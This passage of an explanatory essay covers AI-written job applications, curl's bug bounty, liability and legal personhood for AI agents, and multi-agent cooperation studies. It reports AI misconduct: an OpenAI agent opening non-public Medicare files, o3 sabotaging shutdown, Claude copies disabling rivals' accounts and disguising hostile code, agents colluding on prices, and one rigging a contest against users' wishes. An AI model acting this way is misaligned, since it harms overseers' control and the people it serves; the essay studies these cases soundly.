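The calculation also treats $20 as equally important to everyone, although it may buy a week's food for one applicant and a single lunch for another. A deposit costs suited applicants less because the employer returns it unless the application is found to be baseless. If reviewers mistakenly keep the deposits of 10% of suited applicants and correctly keep those of 80% of unsuited ones, a $20 deposit costs suited applicants $2 on average and unsuited applicants $16. The $16 is still enough to deter an unsuited applicant who expects to gain $10 by applying. But applicants must have the $20 to begin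 with, and reviewers who keep the money have an incentive to find applications baseless.

A cap limits the number of applications without charging applicants. If each person may send six a month, people apply where they think they have the best prospects, because each application uses up one of the six. Applying under a cap therefore shows some interest in the job, but it is little evidence of ability, because unsuited applicants can also send six. A cap also requires an identity check, as some auctions do, because one person can open several accounts.

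### Cover letters on a freelancing website

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened when AI made tailored applications easy to write. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The paper compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

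The average job attracted 29 applications in the first period and 63 in the second. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 within a few minutes. AI probably explains only part of the increase. The second period was slightly shorter, and its sample contains 17% fewer jobs and 46% more applicants, while each applicant sent only 23% more applications. Because the additional applications come mostly from additional people, capping the number each account can send does little to reduce the total.

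Freelancer.com already capped the number of applications its members could send. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that free members could send 6 a month, members who paid $4.99 could send 50, and members who paid $8.95 could send 100. At 9 or 10 cents per application, the price was far too low to discourage applications. The $8.95 plan also included the website's own AI writing tool, which gave members a way to use up their higher cap quickly.

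To measure the signal, Galdin and Silbert had an LLM grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job description. Questions about tailoring counted double, and freelancers got no marks for tailoring if they had copied the proposal almost word for word from another of their own. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between opening the job's page and applying. Even before ChatGPT, this averaged only about a minute and a half, so a signal can be useful without taking much effort.

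Before AI tools spread, scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal improved a freelancer's chances as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, the same difference in score was equivalent to a price cut of about $15. Freelancers who spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to complete the job successfully before the tools spread. Afterward, the score no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less time.

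These comparisons don't show who lost work. To find out, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market, in which effort comes more easily to abler freelancers, and simulated the same market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. The total gain from trade fell by only 1%, because freelancers saved the time they had spent writing and employers paid less for weaker workers. Most of the harm fell on able freelancers, who tended to charge more and could no longer show in writing that they were more able.

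The 19% and 14% come from a simulation, and nobody has observed such a shift. They also depend on inferring ability from the prices and effort that freelancers chose, so a good programmer who saw no point in careful applications would count as less able. And the simulated employers couldn't look for new evidence to replace the letters.

Cui and colleagues studied more than five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023, before and after a freelancing website introduced its writing tool. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and it fell further among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation on the website rose by 22%. The researchers detected no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages.

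This is reassuring about the market as a whole, at least for the first five months after the launch, but employers could have hired the same number of people and chosen different ones. Reputation may also be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also favours people who already have one.

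How much an application letter loses its value as a signal may depend on which parts recruiters care about. In the field experiments of *Labor market signals* (2026), LLMs improved weaker applicants' letters most, but didn't bring them more interview invitations, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that had little influence. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. This helps applicants only if recruiters can recognise such letters.

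### Bug reports with and without a reward

Readers of a cover letter may never find out whether it was misleading, but developers can check whether a reported software flaw is real, though this can take hours. curl, a free program for transferring data, has around thirty billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. From 2019 its maintainers ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats*, the rewards averaged $1,220, and the project confirmed 73 of the first 477 reports.

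In 2025 the share of bug reports that the curl project could confirm fell from above 15% to below 5%. Founder Daniel Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) blames a flood of worthless AI-written reports, along with worse reports from people. At the average reward, even a 5% chance of success was worth $61, a good return on a few minutes with an AI model. Asking reporters to declare their use of AI had worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People Stenberg banned could return under a new account.

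Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026. He rejected an entry fee because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. The arithmetic supports his decision, since with a $1,220 reward, a $20 fee deters only people whose chance of success is below about 1.7%. Without the reward, people would have to pay to help the project.

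The rewards may not have been the main cause of the flood of reports. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, but the number they received stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 noted that reports to curl fell at first after the bounty ended, but later posts on daniel.haxx.se describe a very different problem.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
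|---|---|---|
| Early years of the bounty | about 6 a month | about 15% |
| 2025 | more than double the previous years' rate | under 5% |
| Spring 2026, no reward | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Better AI tools probably explain why more good reports arrived than ever before. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were of high quality. The end of the rewards may have driven away some people who were guessing, but it can't explain the increase in good reports, and maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

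curl's experience separates the two jobs that effort used to do. In 2025 both failed. In 2026 quality recovered, but the number of reports kept rising. For every 100 reports in 2025, fewer than 5 described real security flaws. Twice as many reports at 15% contain 30. Each real flaw also takes much longer to deal with than a false one, because somebody has to write a patch, find out which versions it affects and publish a warning. A team that can settle five reports a week but receives seven will have a backlog of about a hundred after a year.

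By early summer, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, and Stenberg worried that his team would burn out. In July 2026, the project accepted security reports only from customers with paid support contracts. The break gave the maintainers a rest, but many reports kept coming afterwards. Stenberg announced on daniel.haxx.se that from 26 October, reporters must report less serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This also gives attackers more time to exploit those flaws, a risk Stenberg accepts. He doesn't expect the change to reduce the work each report takes.

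Proposed changes to curl's code have caused much less trouble. About 200 automatic checks run on each proposal, and no maintainer has to read it until it passes them. Stenberg now asks people who report security flaws for something similar, a small program that triggers the flaw. An AI model may be able to write such a program for almost nothing, but the program is still good evidence because it works only if the flaw exists. When an institution can easily test a claim, it has little need for the claim to take effort to produce.

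Paying for the wrong thing can still cause a flood of submissions. In the simulated dataset market of *The Market Is the Reward*, AI agents gathered evidence for settling contracts. When they earned money for every report, they filled the record with repeats, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. curl, by contrast, paid only for confirmed flaws, but even under that rule a sender who loses nothing by being wrong can profit from many bad reports.

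### Journals, courts and public consultations

Scientific journals need reviewers for each paper, and most reviewers are other researchers working unpaid. Törnberg argues that the labour of doing research and a professional norm of returning favours kept this system going, and that AI agents weaken both. He proposes that researchers earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers. If every paper needs three reviews, a research group would have to write three for each paper it submits, so the supply of reviews would grow with the number of papers.

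Credits would limit the number of papers only while reviews remain hard to produce. A group that uses AI to write thirty papers can also use it to write ninety shallow reviews. Törnberg recognises this danger, along with the risks of collusion and of shutting out newcomers, and suggests reviewing the reviews. That would help with quality but give reviewers more work. He also describes a journal for AI authors that puts five of his seven principles into practice.

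Other institutions have less freedom to choose their rules. A software project can close for a month, but a court that did so would deny people their rights. Courts commonly charge a filing fee and waive it for people who can't afford it. Those people still had to put effort into writing the claim, but AI can now remove most of that effort. Withdrawing the waiver would keep out the people it exists to protect. A court can more safely require material that bears on the merits of a claim, such as the contract in dispute or a copy of the decision under appeal, and reject incomplete claims before a judge spends time on them.

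In a public consultation, the effort of writing a letter showed how strongly the sender felt, so ten thousand individually written letters against a new road meant more than ten thousand signatures on a petition. If an AI agent can write each letter from a single instruction, the letters mean about as much as the signatures. Identity checks could confirm that ten thousand different people sent them, but not how strongly those people felt. Officials could still learn from the arguments in the letters, but a survey of randomly chosen residents would better show how many people object.

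### Good claims that effort kept out

Effort was an imperfect filter because a skilled programmer who writes poor English may find a tailored application as hard to produce as an unsuited applicant does. Suppose 100 people are interested in a job. Twenty are suited and write easily, ten are suited but find writing hard, and seventy are unsuited. When applying takes a lot of effort, only the first twenty apply. With AI, all 100 apply, and the employer has thirty suited applicants instead of twenty. The first twenty also stop spending $10 each on letters that served mainly to prove they could write them.

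If the employer can interview only twenty people and picks them at random, an average of six will be suited. With a cheap and reliable test, the employer could identify all thirty suited applicants, and the increase in applications would be an improvement. A higher volume can therefore help or harm an institution, depending on how well it can examine what it receives.

On Freelancer.com, AI seems to have made it easier for newcomers to apply just as employers began to pay more attention to reputation, which newcomers lack. People who had never won a job on the website sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterwards. In Cui and colleagues' data, the writing tool improved the letters of weaker writers most, and access to it raised a freelancer's chance of a callback by about 5%, though this estimate is fragile.

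The gain is easier to see for curl. In addition to the confirmed security flaws, about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, according to daniel.haxx.se. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanning tool to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. The flaw might have let an attacker who controlled a server run code on computers that uploaded files there. An entry barrier high enough to give the maintainers a quiet summer could have kept out reports like this one.

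Reviewers can also use AI to read what they receive. Galdin and Silbert found that their LLM's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' did from each other. Such a system could grade sixty proposals in less time than an employer takes to read two. It helps most when the text contains something to check, such as a program that triggers a flaw. It helps less with cover letters that mattered mainly because they took effort, since even a perfect reader can learn little about the applicants if AI has written all their letters equally well.

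## Contracts, liability and punishment when an AI system acts

A court that orders someone to pay damages relies on several ordinary facts about people. It can establish who did the act because each person has one body for life. The person usually owns something the court can take, and is careful beforehand to avoid losing it. If that fails, the state can stop the person, for example by withdrawing a licence or locking them up.

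An AI agent may be hard to punish, because it may have no body, no property and no known fear of loss, and deleting one copy may leave a thousand others running. But when an AI agent represents a principal, the principal can be identified and has money and other things to lose. Much existing law holds the principal responsible for whatever the software did.

### Contracts that no person has read

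In the United States, programs have been able to make binding contracts for about a quarter of a century. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

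The drafters' official comments treat a program as a tool, so the person who uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent if such programs arrived.

Suppose the student tells an agent to pay no more than 300 euros for a bicycle, but the agent agrees to pay 400. If a human friend had negotiated instead, most courts would ask whether the student had given the seller reason to think the friend could agree to that price. A limit the seller never heard about would be no defence. Treating the agent as a tool leads to the same result more directly.

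The student has a better case if the seller knew that something had gone wrong. *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, shows how hard it is to establish what each party knew when programs trade. In April 2017, a fault cut off the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange from outside prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to ask 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, whenever the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price. Quoine's software matched these offers with customers whose positions it was automatically closing, and the trades went through at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

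A contract can be void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. No person on either side knew about these trades as they happened. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had chosen the figure as a precaution against an empty market, and had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and believed such a trader would have seen at once that they were a mistake.

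The majority's test suits programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, because the programmer has in effect made each decision in advance. It fits LLM agents badly. For example, a seller might list a bicycle for 30 euros instead of 300, and the student's agent might note that the seller must have dropped a zero and buy it while the student is asleep. The developer doesn't know about the listing either. If only human knowledge counts, nobody knew about the mistake and the seller is held to the price. A court could treat the agent's notes as the student's knowledge, but the pricing experiments with DeepSeek-R1 suggest that written reasoning can be a poor record of why an agent acted. Mance's question avoids this problem because a court can answer it from the price alone.

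Companies have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and rejected the idea. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but this one applied the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

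### Shopping agents at the door and at the till

An AI agent needs access to an online store before it can make a contract there. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon complained that the agent disguised itself as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon in a preliminary order, reasoning that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

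Those rulings were provisional and left open the main question, which is whether an agent needs the website's permission or only the customer's. If the website's permission is necessary, a website can admit its own agent and shut out the ones customers bring. If the customer's permission is enough, a website may have to serve agents that it can't identify and that might overload it.

American rules on electronic transfers may not protect a consumer whose AI agent makes a mistaken payment. They limit a consumer's loss when somebody takes money without authority, but they exclude transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of payment, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop them. The drafters had in mind cases like a nephew who borrows a bank card and overspends. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person", but a consumer who gave the agent access to the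 account will find it hard to call the payment unauthorised. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act offers some relief to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the individual's own program.

In practice, the student depends on the shop's returns policy or the card company's willingness to reverse the charge. Payment firms are trying to produce better evidence. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, the user digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy. The record can show that an agent went beyond its instructions, but somebody still has to decide who bears the loss. It would not have helped the Anthropic employee whose agent bought him a second, identical snowboard, because the agent had done as he asked.

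### When whoever is liable can't pay

Holding the principal liable gives it enough reason to take precautions only if it can pay the damages. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a precaution costs a firm 5,000 and removes a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000. The expected loss is 10,000, so the precaution is worth taking. A firm that can pay the full damages will take it, because it would otherwise bear that expected loss. A firm with assets of only 100,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is 1,000 and it will skip the precaution.

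In general, with a chance *p* of a loss *L*, assets *A* and a precaution that costs *c*, a firm takes care if

*p* × min(*A*, *L*) > *c*.

Here that means assets above 500,000. A thinly funded firm will also do too much of the risky activity. If the work earns 4,000 before the cost of any precaution, a solvent firm turns it down, because the precaution and the expected damages would each cost more than that. The thinly funded firm accepts the work and expects to keep 3,000, while strangers bear the harm it can't pay for.

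The form of liability also affects whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose the precaution only halves a 2% risk. Under strict liability, a firm pays for accidents even if it was careful, so care saves it 1% of its assets on average and is worthwhile only if those assets exceed 500,000. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays nothing, so care saves it 2% and is worthwhile if its assets exceed 250,000. But to apply a negligence rule, a court must know what careful use of an AI agent looks like, and nobody has much experience of that yet.

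AI representatives are likely to make it more common for the liable party to have no assets to seize. An operation that deals with ten thousand strangers used to need staff and premises, so it usually had assets to seize. One person with a laptop may soon be able to run such an operation with agents. A wealthier principal can shield its assets by putting each agent in a separate company with a small balance, unless a court is willing to hold the principal liable for the companies' debts.

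For an independent AI participant, *A* is whatever its account holds on the day of the judgment. Human debtors with no savings can still lose future wages or, if they have committed a crime, their liberty. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of 100,000 would take care if the accident also carried a punishment they dreaded as much as losing another 400,000. Prison can be that punishment for a person, but no one knows of a reliable equivalent for an AI agent.

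Lawmakers can require firms to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy insurance. An insurer that could see whether a firm took the precaution would charge careless firms about 10,000 more, and they would then spend the 5,000 on it. An insurer that can't tell careful agents from careless ones would have to charge everyone the same, and the incentive would disappear. Lawmakers could also make the developer liable, since it usually has more money than the user. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil goes further and proposes punitive damages when a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the harm after a real catastrophe. But a developer can't supervise what every user asks for, and would pass the cost of careless users on to careful ones.

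### Which AI did it?

All these remedies work only if the victim can name a defendant. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined case set in 2030. Someone lets an AI system improve their slow home internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a group of small open-source agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, the companies all say that their systems stayed within the rules, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

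Tracing the act to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, depends partly on keeping records. But everyone in the chain has a reason to keep poor records, since even a blameless user is safer if nobody can connect the agent to them. Copying an agent is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

An investigator might find the householder, but the householder approved the work with one tap and could hardly have foreseen the result. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a shop employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Suing the shop may be right if its managers hired or supervised badly, but a legal system that could punish only the shop would miss the person best placed to prevent the killing. Arbel and colleagues therefore also want thick identity, which would let the law penalise the right AI agent.

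Their example of what can go wrong is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, and Anna always gets the blame, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them prospers, Anna will willingly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will work. The right unit to punish therefore depends on what the twins want. For AI agents, that unit might be a single conversation, all copies of a model, or a mixed team from several companies.

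Palisade Research, a safety organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, in which case deleting one copy would be a weak penalty. But the models may just have reacted to the more dramatic wording.

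Arbel and colleagues propose a remedy, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that avoids settling such questions. A public register would list its human owners. An AI manager would hold a digital certificate, and only contracts and payments carrying that certificate would count as the company's. The manager could give other agents limited permissions. Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, a manager would have good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. Over time, each surviving company should behave like one agent with stable goals, and would respond to the threat of damages.

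The certificate is a practical way to trace acts to people, provided the law makes it compulsory, as Arbel and colleagues say it must. The argument from survival is weaker. If the 1% risk in Shavell's example arises every year, a careless company with assets of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of avoiding an accident for ten years, and over that time it saves the 50,000 that a careful rival spends on precautions. Competition would favour the careless company unless the law also required enough capital or insurance. Companies run by people face the same pressure, but their managers can go to prison.

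Copying an AI system could also separate debts from the money to pay them. Gurney and Morstatter point out that an ordinary service contract ties together a lasting identity, skill, the duty to perform, liability and the right to payment. In one arrangement they simulated, a copy inherits its original's duties but not its money. A customer may then have the right to sue the copy but be unable to collect anything.

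### Should an AI system own property?

An A-corp still has human owners, but under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the AI systems themselves would hold the property and make the contracts. They think that, without such rights, capable AI systems and people would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by striking first whatever the other does. A promise not to harm AI systems wouldn't help much, because people could break it whenever that suited them. Repeated trade is more dependable, since whoever breaks a contract also loses the next one. Property would also give courts something to take, so an agent with 600,000 in its account, unlike one with nothing, would have a reason to spend 5,000 on the precaution.

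Some critics think existing law is adequate. The legal scholar Jack Balkin wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people when machines cause benefits or injuries. Maarten Herbosch argued in 2025 that AI agents were too limited, and had to consult people too often, for legal personality to make much sense. Arbel and colleagues reply that this objection is already out of date. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl believe that existing technical and commercial systems constrain agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy them.

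Others expect harm. Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning businesses run by algorithms because criminals would have the most use for them. He also feared that such businesses would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues answer that countries could require registration for access to their markets and to computing power. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Another worry, similar to Christiano's about agency rents, is that AI systems with property rights could accumulate enough wealth to dominate the economy while obeying every law.

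Idaho prohibited legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots, but the European Commission did not take up the suggestion.

The case for letting AI agents own property rests mainly on situations where no responsible principal exists or none could have prevented the harm. If a solvent person or firm could have prevented it, giving the agent its own account mostly helps them escape liability. A rule letting injured parties collect from the agent's assets as well as the principal's would meet this objection, but it would also remove much of the principal's reason for setting up the account.

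### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The company says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the following timeline, based on documents the government released in November.

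| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
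| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

Nobody had to work out which company's agent was responsible, but only because OpenAI had kept records, searched them and owned up. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that staff had also treated the matter as technical and so written to technical counterparts. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to attend, and Kwon apologised on the company's behalf, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian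 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

So the company has answered to parliament and the press, but not to a court. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if someone had, a prosecution might have been difficult. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. The agent is not a person in law, and OpenAI says it learned of the access only in August. As in *Quoine*, the rule depends on a human state of mind that may not exist.

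On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that a company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone knew what the agent was doing, only that the company's precautions were inadequate. The government also plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The recommendations themselves create no reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government intends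 to introduce legislation in 2027.

To deter companies from concealing incidents, the law must make concealment more expensive than reporting. If reporting an incident costs a company 1 million in lost business and legal fees, and a concealed incident has a 5% chance of being discovered, the fine for concealment must exceed 20 million. The Australian government is expected to protect companies that report promptly. If such protection reduced the cost of reporting to 200,000, a fine of just over 4 million would be enough.

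Since June, OpenAI has begun monitoring its training runs in real time, and Kwon said it had told the state of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours. A 48-hour legal deadline would have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not have shortened the nine days the news then took to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

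## Norms, trust and shared understanding

Most people keep their promises without thinking about a court. A seller who has agreed by message to sell the student a bicycle for 240 euros will usually turn down an offer of 250 an hour later, although nobody would sue over 10 euros. The economist Douglass North called such unwritten rules informal constraints. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), he argued that conventions, codes of conduct and norms help explain why the same written law works differently in different societies. Written rules can strengthen the unwritten ones, for instance by making it easier to find out who has cheated. An AI representative told to get the best price may take the 250 euros unless its training or instructions include the norm of keeping promises.

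*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes communities that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them, using rules they made themselves. Many writers had expected ruin unless the state took control or somebody divided up the property, because each user gains by taking a little more and shares the damage with everyone else.

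Fishers in Alanya, a Turkish port, listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who stayed at a good spot out of turn would meet the person entitled to it, so watching for cheats took almost no effort. Ostrom found that in commons that lasted, the users, or guards answerable to them, usually did the watching, and penalties began small and rose with each offence. A small fine is enough to remind a fisher who broke the rules in a bad week, and it shows the others that they aren't the only ones obeying them.

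All this depends on the same people meeting again, recognising one another and caring what their neighbours think. Some of these conditions still hold with an AI representative, because its principal lives in the village, but few hold with an independent AI participant that can come back under another name.

### AI agents in a shared fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested LLM agents in a simulated commons called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what the others took and talk freely. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. With *h* tons in the lake, a total catch of *x* leaves the stock no smaller next month if

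2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, or *x* ≤ *h*/2.

A full lake supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If every agent takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, and the third month's fishing empties the lake. Each agent still has an incentive to overfish, because taking 11 tons instead of 10 gains it a ton. The group must then catch two tons less the next month to refill the lake, but the agent's share of that loss is only 0.4 tons.

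The researchers ran each model five times in each of three similar settings: the fishery, a pasture and a polluted river.

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months, out of 15 | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0 | 1.0–1.8 |

Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they didn't work out how their own catch would later affect the group. The resource lasted significantly longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody did the same, which supports this explanation. If it is right, much of the failure was due to bad forecasting, and newer models may do much better than these 2024 ones.

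Better forecasting would not deal with a participant who doesn't care about the others. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The resource then lasted the year in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 units to 35. In one run, the four persuaded the newcomer to take less. GovSim lets agents talk between harvests but has none of the rising penalties that Ostrom found in lasting commons, so it can't show how well agents would use such penalties.

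Researchers have since run GovSim with newer models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relations between agents by linking five of them in a chain, a star or a tree, much as villagers may know only some of their neighbours. Like *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), it uses the same model for all the agents in a team. This prevents differences in ability from affecting the comparison, but a real fishery would probably have agents from several developers, and some might be good at persuading the others to take small catches.

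### Groups of Claude agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which groups of its Claude models had to do more than share a resource. The groups did well when no agent needed another's results. Forty-five agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws and found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the code. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per amount of text processed.

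Groups of agents struggled to build one thing together. Anthropic gave up to 80 agents twelve hours to write a computer game. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but few entered the common version because they often conflicted. Two later models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. All the games were bad. Assigning the agents to teams or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference, so formal structure did not make up for not knowing how to work together.

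Some problems arose because the agents were too alike. When 30 of them started a project at the same time, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all cheated at once. A commons can survive a few members cheating, but probably not all of them cheating in the same week.

The agents readily formed a norm when it was profitable. In one market, three to eight sellers had identical costs, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The sellers showed the restraint that most GovSim agents lacked, but here it meant higher prices for their customers.

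Groups of agents also handled private knowledge badly. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and each agent also held a fact that the others needed. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same weakness, so this result alone doesn't show that agents are worse committee members than people.

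In an experiment run 120 times for each model, Anthropic gave three copies of the model conflicting orders. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival work and disguised hostile code as someone else's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

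Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't follow naturally from greater intelligence or from good behaviour by each agent alone. It notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise concludes from real cases that individually safe agents are often unsafe as a group. Mythos 5's record suggests, though, that later models can learn to make peace. An employer could also have prevented some of the sabotage by an ordinary measure, denying each agent the power to lock the others out.

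However, agents that settle their conflicts peacefully may fail their principals. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. One of them looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own language. The losers conceded gracefully and abandoned what their users had asked for. Human negotiators also sometimes settle too early, but they can usually ask their clients first.

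### Markets that people can no longer read

People rely on knowledge they don't have. A patient takes a drug without understanding its chemistry because they can rely on researchers, regulators and courts. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, calls this pooled knowledge societal understanding and argues that AI agents could undermine it. He wrote the paper for a meeting of central bankers and deliberately describes a bad scenario, but he thinks AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh the dangers.

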